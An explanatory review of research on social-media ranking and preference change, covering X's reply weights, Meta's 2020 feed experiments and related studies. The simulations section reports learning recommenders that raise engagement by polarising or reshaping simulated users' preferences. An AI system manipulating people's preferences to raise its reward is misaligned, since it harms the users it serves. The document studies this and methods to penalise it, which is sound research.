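| Cluster | X's amplification | Ruth | Her grandfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Openness to change | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Self-enhancement | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-transcendence | 4 | 1 | 2 |

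The correlation with X's order is −0.4 for Ruth and 0.4 for her grandfather, although the ranking favours the same values for both of them. The gap between the parties could arise in the same way. If Republicans on average give more weight to tradition and security than Democrats, a ranking that amplifies conservation values for everyone will match Republicans' values more closely. Democrats would still have reason to complain, because posts about things they care about would move down the feed. But the gap wouldn't show that X had learned to provoke Democrats in particular.

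Most people value caring highly, so a ranking that demotes it will tend to correlate negatively with almost anyone's values. This may account for much of the overall result.

To test whether the flywheel operates on individuals, researchers would need to estimate amplification separately for each user. They could then compare people who hold the same values. If the explanation is right, those who often reply to posts they dislike should see their values demoted more than those who rarely reply. Better still, X could randomly assign users to different reply weights and measure what each group sees.

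Without a comparison with strangers' feeds, we can't tell how much of the 0.302 correlation with followed accounts reflects values that most people share. The labels may also have raised this figure. *Whose Values?* found that, for eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and societal security, how much people cared about a value predicted how strongly they saw it in posts. The researchers then adjusted the labels to each person's perceptions. Two people who follow the same accounts could therefore get different labels for the same posts, with each person's labels closer to their own values.

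### Whether users want the posts they see

Asking people about the posts in their feed is a more direct way to find out whether it serves them. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten posts that the ranked feed would have shown and the ten most recent posts from followed accounts. They showed the person these posts in random order and asked whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Because people judged posts from their own feeds, the results don't depend on a list of values shared by everyone.

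Users rated the ranked posts 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones overall, but rated the ranked political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen ranked post would be rated higher than a randomly chosen recent one about 52 per cent of the time overall, but about 45 per cent of the time when both were political. These percentages are approximate because users could answer only yes, no or indifferent.

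The political posts that Twitter's ranking selected were angrier than the most recent ones by 0.75 standard deviations, and they made readers angrier by 0.37. Ranked posts also left people feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). Across all topics, readers of the ranked posts felt more anger, sadness and anxiety, but also more happiness.

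These results fit only partly with those of Epstein and colleagues. People wanted the posts chosen by the ranking slightly more, though we might expect them to want those posts less if the ranking generally worked against what they care about. This may be because people enjoy a funny or useful post whatever values it expresses, and most of the conflict with their values occurs in politics. The ranking could also have changed in the roughly nineteen months between the two studies.

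Milli and colleagues then ranked the same posts, about twenty for each person, by how much that person said they wanted to see them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection. They also contained less hostility between political groups, almost entirely because they included fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection. Giving people what they say they want could make their feeds more pleasant without making the feeds fairer to opponents. The researchers caution that X has far more than twenty posts to choose from, and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome.

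Milli and colleagues recruited the participants through a site for paid online work. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56 per cent, compared with 43 per cent in the survey). If the ranking suited Democrats less well in 2023 too, the audit may overstate how much Twitter's users in general disliked the political tweets it selected.

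Both studies also use followed accounts as their baseline, but the ranking helps determine which accounts people follow. Ruth may have followed a provocative account because For You kept showing it to her. Posts from that account then count as her own choice. If this happens often, comparing the two feeds will miss some of the ranking's influence.

### X's changes to the weight on replies

X released new code for its feed on 20 January 2026 (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). It released the weights in use on 13 August, and copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like, according to Antipov's Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Four days later, the journal published the study by Epstein and colleagues.

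Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in a post on 18 August, reproduced in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. He agreed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to make people angry) and that angry replies had led people to see more of it. But he wrote that this was "no longer true". In July, X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which he said had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

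Bier's statement is better evidence for the loop than the 65 or so replies in the study, since X's staff could observe what happened across the whole platform. But it supports only the claim that angry replies brought people more provocative posts, not that this explains the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Bier also published no figures on the improvement. Engadget's writer saw no improvement, but was judging only from their own feed.

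According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the August code release, the model predicts about sixty actions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply has a weight of 5. When the user and the author of an original post follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight. This raises it from 5 to 20, so the boost multiplies the weight by four rather than fifteen.

According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's analysis of a later release, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by early December. The table shows how much a predicted reply counted compared with a predicted like in each version.

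| Version of the weights | Likes equal to one reply |
|---|---|
| 2023, as first published | 54 |
| 2023 file, as cited by Epstein and colleagues | Up to 27 |
| August 2026, most posts | 10 |
| August 2026, original posts by mutual followers | 40 |
| December 2026, posts by mutual followers | 28 |

A lower ratio alone doesn't prove that replies matter less, because X has also replaced the model that predicts them. We can illustrate the friend boost by applying the August weights to Ruth's two posts. Suppose the hen-rescue video comes from a friend who follows her back, and the mocking post comes from a stranger. X also multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75.

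- hen-rescue video without the boost: 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.002 = 0.06
- hen-rescue video with the boost: 0.5 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.002 = 0.09
- mocking post from a stranger: 0.75 × (0.5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.02) = 0.079

The boost moves the friend's video above the stranger's post. But if the mocking post comes from a politician or journalist Ruth follows who doesn't follow her back, X doesn't apply the discount, so the post scores 0.105 and still ranks first. Epstein and colleagues measured amplification among posts from followed accounts, so the change may do less to reduce the problem they found than to reduce provocation by strangers.

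In the December code, X also labels posts that push people to reply. According to the label's description, the ranking will not count predicted replies to those posts. Mick couldn't confirm that this was in force, because one of the switches that control it isn't in the public code. The label also seems to target posts that openly ask for replies, so a post that makes Ruth angry without asking her for anything might not receive it.

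Even if X predicts each user's behavior accurately, it applies the same published weights to everyone. One person may reply mainly to congratulate friends and another mainly to argue with strangers, but apart from the boost for mutual followers, the formula counts a likely reply from either of them equally when ranking posts. X could learn a separate weight for each user, or it could ask people what they want and rank posts by their stated values, as *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) proposes.

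## Whether recommenders change preferences: simulations and experiments

X scores each post by what a user is likely to do with it right away. Researchers call this kind of recommender myopic. Other recommenders are designed to maximise engagement over weeks or months, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which sequences of actions bring the most reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes growing interest in this approach, with notable work by YouTube and Meta. A program that plans ahead may get more reward by changing a user's preferences than by catering to the ones she already has.

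### How changing users can raise engagement

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender's predictions can improve either because the model gets better or because its users become easier to predict. The user base can become easier to predict without anyone's preferences changing. Suppose a model predicts 60 users correctly 90 per cent of the time and 40 others 50 per cent of the time, so its overall accuracy is 74 per cent. If 20 of the users who are harder to predict get annoyed and leave, accuracy rises to 80 per cent.

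The users who stay can also change. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some preferences bring more engagement than others. There may be more content to satisfy them, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Suppose Ruth has a 30 per cent chance of clicking a hen video and a 10 per cent chance of clicking one about large families, but seeing ten family videos would raise her chance of clicking the next one to 60 per cent. A myopic recommender shows her hen videos and gets about 30 clicks from 100 recommendations. A recommender that plans ahead can show her ten family videos, most of which she ignores, and then get about 54 clicks from ninety more.

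Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a program would discover such a strategy by itself. They simulated five users, each with a starting chance of clicking posts from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The most left-wing user's chances were 40, 10 and 10 per cent. Citing research on polarisation, they added a rule that posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click posts from their own side, up to 75 per cent. The program made 30 recommendations to each user and earned a point for every click.

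With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked, and switched to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. If the right-wing posts brought the most left-wing user to the limit of polarisation by the halfway point, the program would get about 14 clicks over the session, compared with 12 if it showed left-wing posts throughout. The program could not gain by polarising the centrist user, and its recommendations to that user followed their initial preferences.

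A much simpler strategy, which recommended sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the most successful one, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the program kept learning to polarise users when a safer strategy did about as well. But the simpler strategy also showed each user about three posts from the opposing side by chance, so some of its clicks may have come from polarisation too. The simulation shows that a standard learning method can find and exploit a way to change users if one exists, but not whether real users respond like the simulated ones.

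### Drift without planning

A myopic recommender has no incentive to show Ruth something she dislikes now to get more clicks later. Krueger and colleagues caution that removing the incentive to change people does not prevent change or give the system an incentive to keep people as they are.

A model by Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, shows how drift can happen anyway. As in matrix factorisation, a list of numbers p represents the user's preferences and another list v represents an item. Both have length 1, and their product p · v measures how much the user likes the item. After she sees it, her new preferences are proportional to

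p + η(p · v)v,

where η sets how easily she is influenced. The result is then rescaled to length 1. If she likes the item, her preferences move towards it, and if she dislikes it, they move away.

Suppose Ruth's preferences are (0.8, 0.6), where the first number is her liking for hen videos and the second her liking for cookery videos. A hen video is (1, 0), and η is 0.5. The product p · v is 0.8, so the rule adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to her first number and gives (1.2, 0.6). Rescaling makes this about (0.89, 0.45). The table shows how her liking for an item would change from three starting levels if she saw it repeatedly.

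| Times shown | Liked at first | Barely liked at first | Slightly disliked at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.61 | −0.61 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | −0.99 |

After ten showings, Ruth likes an item she barely liked at first almost as much as one she liked from the start. Dean and Morgenstern conclude that getting high ratings is nearly trivial in this model, because a recommender only has to find something the user likes slightly and keep showing it.

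A myopic recommender would always choose hen videos for Ruth, since her preference for them is 0.8 and her preference for cookery is 0.6. After five hen videos, her preference for cookery would have fallen to 0.1, although she never saw a cookery video she disliked. If the recommender alternated between hens and cookery, each pair of videos would return her preferences to 0.8 and 0.6. Dean and Morgenstern give a general method for finding a mix of items that keeps a user's preferences roughly constant, provided the available items are varied enough.

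The size of these effects depends on η. If η were 0.01, five hen videos would raise Ruth's liking for them only from 0.80 to 0.81. The rule also leaves out boredom, which has the opposite effect. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people soon tire of very similar recommendations.

Some ways of training a myopic recommender can also bring back the incentive to change users. Krueger and colleagues studied population-based training, which runs several copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Each copy optimises only its next prediction, but selection favours copies whose users have become easier to predict. In a simulated news service, this made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. Moving the copies between groups of users, so that none could benefit from changing its own group, removed the problem in simple tests but didn't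 work well in the simulated news service. A company that runs several myopic recommenders for months and keeps the one with the most engagement may be making the same kind of selection by hand.

### Forecasting and penalising shifts

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a recommender would change people before releasing it. Their method starts with records of the items that earlier recommenders showed people and the items those people chose. A neural network is trained to infer a person's current preferences from their history, so that the inferred preferences predict the person's next choice well. This training requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and Carroll and colleagues use a fixed formula in which the more a person likes an item, the more likely they are to pick it.

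The company can then use the network in place of real users. It gives the network Ruth's history, lets the new recommender select some items, and draws a choice at random from the network's prediction of what she would pick. It adds this simulated choice to her history and repeats the process. Many such runs produce a forecast of how her preferences would change under the new recommender.

To judge the forecast, the company needs some idea of which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues choose "safe shifts", meaning paths for people's preferences that they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag any recommender that takes preferences far from them. This lets them avoid defining a harmful change. One safe shift keeps preferences as they were at the start. The other, which they call natural, is how preferences would change if the recommender picked items at random.

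They measure the distance from a safe path by comparing how much the user likes the items she chooses with how much she would have liked them if her preferences had followed that path. If Ruth's liking for a family video is 0.9 in December, but her January preferences would have put it at 0.2, the video adds 0.7 to the distance from her initial preferences. A company can then train the recommender to maximise

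liking under current preferences + liking under initial preferences + liking under natural preferences.

A recommender can no longer earn the full reward by changing Ruth's preferences to match what it shows her, because the items must also suit the preferences she had before and those she might otherwise have developed.

Nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They represented preferences as positions on a circle and started all users near 130 degrees. Users near 80 or 270 degrees chose more predictably, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those points. The table shows the total scores over a session.

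| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but its users would have got nothing from the same items if they had kept their initial preferences. The myopic recommender shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but by less. The penalised long-run recommender had the highest sum, partly because Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximise that sum. It had 30 per cent less engagement than the unpenalised version. They describe this loss as slight, but a company that sells advertising might disagree.

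These recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves. A real company would have to train on the neural network's forecasts instead. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised long-run recommender still scored 15.52, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one, so the forecasts were good enough to be useful in this simulation. However, Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting preferences, and they note that not every real platform will offer the same opportunity. Real people's preferences may also depend on beliefs about the world, and the network could need far more data to capture this.

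### Choosing a baseline

Neither safe path is a satisfactory standard. If the standard is Ruth's preferences in January, the system is penalized when she discovers something new. Carroll and colleagues introduced the random recommender because people's preferences also change naturally. Ideally, they would compare Ruth with a version of herself who could look through all the content and choose freely, but no such data exist.

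A random feed still influences people, because its content depends on what others have uploaded. If a third of all videos were about football, about a third of Ruth's random feed would be too, and her "natural" preferences might include football. In the simulation, random recommendations also shifted users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the unpenalised recommenders.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call penalising the wrong preference shifts a promising idea but find its execution lacking. They argue that a system can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones without knowing the user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may like a film but wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like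 to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender could help him by gradually giving him a taste for mushrooms, or could trap him in a preference he doesn't want by never showing him a mushroom recipe.

People also care how their preferences change. Ruth might be glad to become more traditional after reading and thinking about it, but object if the same change came from a feed designed to keep her watching. Krueger and colleagues similarly say that designers shouldn't try to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

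Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could tell users what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. It could also ask for their consent before showing something likely to change them, much as film ratings warn viewers. They acknowledge that a system might get around this by first changing people's meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer. If Ruth says in December that she is happy to have become more traditional, her feed may have produced that opinion as well. Asking her beforehand, in January, would avoid the problem, but she may not yet know enough about the alternatives to give a useful answer.

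### Users who resist drift

The models described so far treat users as passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead models people who notice their opinions drifting and respond by clicking less. Each person has an opinion between −1 and 1. When someone clicks, their new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the opinions of people around them and the opinion expressed in the content. When they don't click, only the first two count.

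For one person with no social network, the rule after a click is

new opinion = α × original opinion + β × current opinion + (1 − α − β) × recommended opinion.

Suppose Ruth starts at 0 on some question, and the system always recommends content at 1. Let α be 0.4 and β be 0.3. If she clicks everything, her opinion rises to 0.3 after one step and eventually settles at about 0.43. But she might decide to halve her chance of clicking whenever her opinion is at least 0.2 away from where it began, which would happen after her first click. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that, under such a policy, her chance of clicking eventually falls to zero and her opinion returns to 0.

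This protects her opinion, but she misses everything she might have enjoyed watching. Someone who cares more about entertainment than about keeping their opinion would do better to keep clicking. In the version with a social network, videos Ruth has stopped watching can still influence her through her friends.

The loss of interest is complete partly because the researchers defined the policy so that a person's chance of clicking can fall but never recover. A real user might return to the app once her opinion had moved back. The policy also requires Ruth to remember her original opinion and notice how far it has shifted, which may be difficult if the change takes a year.

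### Displayed predictions and people's own ratings

Experiments have found that a number on a screen can affect how much people say they like something. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, reports three laboratory experiments. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), an earlier paper by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, describes the first in detail.

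The researchers showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known television comedy, which none of them had seen. Some people received a prediction of how they would rate it, supposedly from a recommender system but actually chosen at random to be either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. The researchers told some of these people that the system was at an early stage of development and its prediction was tentative. A control group of 29 saw no prediction. Everyone then rated the episode.

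In the second experiment, also on television programmes, the researchers shifted a working recommender's predictions up or down. In the third, they varied the size of the shift for the same person.

People's ratings moved towards the predictions they had seen. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people start from a number they are given and don't adjust far enough away from it. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so the researchers concluded that the number alone didn't cause it. The shift in ratings was roughly proportional to the shift in the predictions.

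Anchoring can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose Ruth would have given a programme 3.5 stars, but seeing the system's prediction of 4.5 pulls her rating up to 3.9. The system's measured error shrinks from 1.0 to 0.6 stars, although its prediction is no better. The system then uses the 3.9 as a measure of her taste when predicting what she and others will like.

A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean that Ruth enjoyed the programme more. She may have been unsure how to turn her experience into stars and used the prediction as a guide. In later experiments, the researchers asked people how much they would pay for songs, because a change in those amounts is harder to explain as uncertainty about a rating scale. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* reports that randomly assigned recommendations changed the amounts people named, even after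 accounting for their musical preferences. According to the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management, each extra star raised the amount by 10 to 15 per cent.

Both kinds of experiment measured how people judged particular items soon after seeing a prediction. They provide good evidence that recommenders can influence preferences in this narrow sense. Showing a lasting change in taste would require measuring later choices, made without a prediction in view, and showing a change in values would require finding effects across many kinds of choice.

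### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms followed users for much longer. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a campaign that ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos for a random tenth of its users. It stopped for each user as soon as one of the videos appeared in their feed.

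Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the first group received at least one reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the second. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75 per cent more than the second between 1 and 5 a.m., and 2.18 per cent more overall. Eight weeks later, their late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher. Their total use was about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, and then the difference faded.

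Luo and colleagues believe that the campaign retrained the recommender. Before the campaign, the system had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had little data showing that they liked them. The campaign put such a video in their feeds, and the system used their reactions to update its profiles of them. It then kept recommending related videos after the campaign ended. If this is right, the campaign revealed tastes that people already had, and the lasting change was in the system's profiles of them.

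### A changed profile or a changed person

To test this explanation, Luo and colleagues split viewing into two parts:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos watched.

Suppose Ruth's feed contains 16 videos about games a day and she watches a quarter of them, or four. If the system starts recommending 24 and she still watches a quarter, the system's profile of her has changed and she watches six. If it keeps recommending 16 but she now watches six of them, her preferences may have changed. She watches six videos in both cases, so we can't tell which happened just by counting what she watches.

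In the experiment, categories that often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds, such as games, anime and sport, took up a larger share of recommendations, while books and cars took up a smaller share. People also watched a larger share of what the system recommended in almost every category, but the increase was not clearly related to how closely a category was linked to celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues argue that a new taste for celebrities would have raised viewing most in the related categories. They think the general increase came from the system choosing better videos within each category.

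People might instead have become more attached to the app as a whole, which would also raise viewing across categories. Luo and colleagues can't rule this out completely, but they note that the campaign didn't change how long people watched live broadcasts, which the short-video recommender doesn't select. But a habit of staying up to scroll through short videos could produce the same pattern, and that would be a change in the person's behaviour.

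The figures for categories are also less convincing than those for time spent. Games' share of the feed was 3.85 per cent higher than in the comparison group during the campaign and 3.89 per cent higher over the next eight weeks. Books' share was 2.42 per cent lower and then 2.41 per cent lower. We might expect these differences to grow as the system learned and then fade. Because they stayed steady, the two groups could by chance have had slightly different tastes from the start. The main check that the groups were similar covered demographics and time spent on the app, but not what people watched. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.58 per cent in the later weeks, much less than games, which is odd if the system had mainly learned that people liked celebrities.

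The statistical calculations also appear to treat each day of one person's use as an independent observation, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The increases in use during the campaign are large enough to survive a correction for this, but the shifts between categories may not be.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a brief change to a feed can affect behaviour for weeks, but weaker evidence that an updated profile was the reason. The platform could have separated this explanation from a direct effect on users by restoring the pre-campaign profiles of a random half of the treated users when the campaign ended. If those users had kept using the app more than the comparison group, the campaign would have changed their behaviour directly. If their increase had disappeared while the other half's continued, the new profiles would have been responsible.

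Even that test would measure only what people watched and for how long. Luo and colleagues did not survey users, so we don't know whether anyone was glad to have watched the extra videos or cared less about getting enough sleep.

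## Facebook and Instagram in 2020: selective exposure and altered feeds

What people see on a platform depends partly on what it recommends and partly on what they choose. Psychologists were studying such choices long before feeds existed. In *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), Leon Festinger argued that people feel discomfort, which he called dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with one another or with something they have done. He predicted that people would seek information that reduces dissonance and avoid information that increases it. A study from the same year gave this prediction some support. New car owners read advertisements for the car they had just bought more often than advertisements for cars they had considered and turned down.

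David Sears and Jonathan Freedman reviewed the evidence for selective exposure in 1967 and found it weaker than most people assumed. Surveys showed that audiences for political messages tended to agree with them already. But when experimenters let people choose between material that supported their views and material that opposed them, some groups preferred the first, some preferred the second and some had no preference. Sears and Freedman suggested that people may come across supportive material through circumstance, without seeking it, which they called de facto selectivity. For example, a farmer who goes to market to sell sheep hears other farmers' opinions there.

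Later work supports both ideas. In 2009, William Hart, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues pooled 91 studies and found that people moderately preferred information that agreed with their views, by 0.36 standard deviations. The preference reversed when opposing information would help them achieve a goal.

Ruth's circumstances can explain much of her feed, whether or not she wants to see the posts in it. She follows other hen-keepers because of the hens. If many of them go to church and post about it, she will see those posts even if the app shows her everything in chronological order. A recommender that groups her with similar users then adds more posts about church.

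### What is available, shown and clicked

Researchers separate the user's influence from the algorithm's by counting posts at three points: what a person's friends and followed accounts share, what the platform shows, and what the person clicks. In 2015, Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic, who all worked at Facebook, did this for 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. About 24 per cent of the political and other serious news that liberals' friends shared came from the other side, compared with 35 per cent for conservatives. Facebook's ranking lowered the chance of seeing such stories by about 8 per cent for liberals and 5 per cent for conservatives. Users' own choices lowered the chance of opening them by a further 6 per cent for liberals and 17 per cent for conservatives.

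Clicking had a larger effect than ranking for conservatives, while the two effects were about equal for liberals. Users' choices and Facebook's influence are less separate than they look, because the ranking learns from earlier clicks and Facebook suggests some of the friends and groups whose posts later count as available.

Sandra González-Bailón, David Lazer and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023). They covered 208 million American adults and about 640,000 links to political news, posted between September 2020 and February 2021. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, describes how they compared the users who could have seen each link, those who did see it, and those who clicked, liked, commented on or reshared it. For each group they calculated

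segregation = average conservative share of the audience for news that conservatives saw − the same average for news that liberals saw.

Suppose there are only two news sites. One has 80 conservative readers and 20 liberal ones, and the other has the reverse. The average conservative reads a site whose audience is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent conservative, and the average liberal reads one whose audience is 32 per cent conservative. Segregation is the difference between these shares, 0.36. It was about the same on Facebook, around 0.35, among the people who saw each site's news.

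Segregation increased at each step from available to seen to clicked. Festinger would have predicted the increase from seen to clicked, which favours the account in which people get what they would choose for themselves. The increase from available to seen is harder to attribute, because it reflects Facebook's ranking but also how often people log in, how far they scroll and what they clicked before. Segregation was also much stronger in posts from Pages and groups than in posts from friends. This again suggests choice, since people choose groups for their politics more than they choose friends that way.

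Misinformation, by contrast, had a mostly conservative audience from the start, and neither ranking nor sharing made that audience more conservative. All of these findings concern links to political news, which made up only 3.9 per cent of what users saw.

### Real and automated viewers on YouTube

Early audits of YouTube often used automated accounts. Muhammad Haroon, Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 of them, had each watch videos with a particular political slant, and then followed the recommendations. The recommended videos matched the slant and became more partisan as the accounts followed more of them, especially for right-leaning accounts. Unlike people, however, these accounts watched whatever YouTube suggested.

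Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube in 2020. A small group did most of the viewing of extremist channels, and its members had expressed high resentment towards Black people or women in an earlier survey. Many of them subscribed to the channels or reached them through links on other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such channels to people who weren't already watching similar ones.

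A 2024 study by Homa Hosseinmardi, Duncan Watts and colleagues combined the two methods. Several automated accounts watched the videos a real person had watched, in the same order, so that YouTube would treat them all as that person. One account then continued with the person's actual choices, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. The difference between the accounts shows what the person's choices added.

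Accounts that relied on the recommendations ended up with less partisan viewing than the real people did, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisans. A system that treated users as closer to the average than they were would produce this pattern. This gives some support to the view that recommenders fit users to fixed profiles, although the error made viewing less partisan. The profile was also easy to change. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside each video lost their slant after about 30 videos, though the home page took longer.

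Matching the automated accounts to people shows what YouTube would have recommended, but not whether the recommendations would have changed anyone. To test this, Naijia Liu, Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they randomly assigned participants to see balanced or slanted recommendations on subjects such as gun control and the minimum wage. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on policy opinions. This is evidence against the idea that a feed can quickly reshape people, but each participant saw the altered recommendations only briefly.

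### Replacing the ranked feed

Meta's experiments in 2020 lasted much longer. Before that year's presidential election, the company agreed to work with 17 academics on a series of studies. The academics agreed in advance to publish whatever they found, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *New Studies Investigate Exposure to Misinformation and Deceptive Online Networks*. Meta invited people to take part through notices at the top of their feeds. For one experiment, it showed the invitation to 14.6 million Facebook users, and about 1.3 per cent accepted.

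Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of removing algorithmic ranking in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they studied 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, whom they randomly assigned to keep the ranked feed or get a chronological one, with the newest posts first.

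People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms, and liked and commented less. On Facebook, they saw about 15 per cent more political content and over two thirds more content from sources that Meta classed as untrustworthy, but about half as much uncivil content. Iyer also notes that some participants shifted time to TikTok and YouTube, which also rank their feeds.

Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in participants' affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. They also found no significant difference in how far participants' views on issues divided along party lines, in knowledge of the campaign or in reported turnout.

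A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from some people's feeds and also found no effect on polarisation. A third experiment showed users fewer posts from like-minded sources, meaning friends, Pages and groups that share the user's political leaning. Cross-cutting sources have the opposite leaning. The table compares the average Facebook feed in each condition. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

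| Feed | Like-minded | Cross-cutting | Everything else | Like-minded posts per cross-cutting post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked, unaltered | 53.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% | 2.6 |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 33.2% | 2.6 |
| Ranked, no reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 29.2% | 2.6 |
| Ranked, fewer like-minded sources | 36.2% | 27.9% | 35.9% | 1.3 |

Facebook's ranking raised the shares of like-minded and cross-cutting posts in the same proportion, at the expense of posts from sources with no clear leaning. The ratio of like-minded to cross-cutting posts was 2.6 to 1 with or without ranking, so the lean towards people's own side came mainly from their friends and the Pages and groups they followed. This fits selective exposure, or the circumstances that Sears and Freedman described, better than an algorithm that sorts people by party. As on X, however, years of ranked feeds may have influenced whom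 people followed.

### Reducing posts from like-minded sources

In the third experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months, reporting the results in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They first measured the sources of posts seen by all American adults who used Facebook. The median user got 50.4 per cent of posts from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from cross-cutting ones. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

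The measurement depends on a profile of each user, a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning) produced by a Facebook model. The researchers treated anyone above 0.5 as conservative and everyone else as liberal. A Page's score was the average score of the people who followed it or shared its posts. If Ruth scores 0.3 and follows a hen-keeping Page that scores 0.62, its advice on chicken feed counts as cross-cutting content. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the slant of the posts themselves, so their experiment changed the political leanings of the sources in users' feeds but may have changed the values expressed there much less.

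For people in the treatment group, Facebook lowered the ranking of everything from like-minded sources, political or not, as far as it could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. On a typical day, a person in the comparison group saw 267 posts, including 143 from like-minded sources. A person in the treatment group saw 255, including 92 from like-minded sources. The treatment group therefore saw 51 fewer posts from like-minded sources a day, or about 4,600 fewer over three months. Only 6.9 per cent of the median user's feed was political. If that share applied to the missing posts, the treatment removed three or four political posts a day.

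The researchers then compared the groups on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation, extreme views, opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight differences were no larger than 0.03 standard deviations. The eighth measure was how consistently people's votes and views of the candidates followed their ideology. On that measure, the group that saw fewer like-minded posts was more partisan by 0.056 standard deviations. The study could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight measures. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person at the median past about 5 per cent of the population.

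Averages can hide opposite effects on different people, so Nyhan and colleagues also looked at subgroups defined by traits such as ideology, political knowledge and how one-sided people's feeds had been. None of the 272 estimates was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

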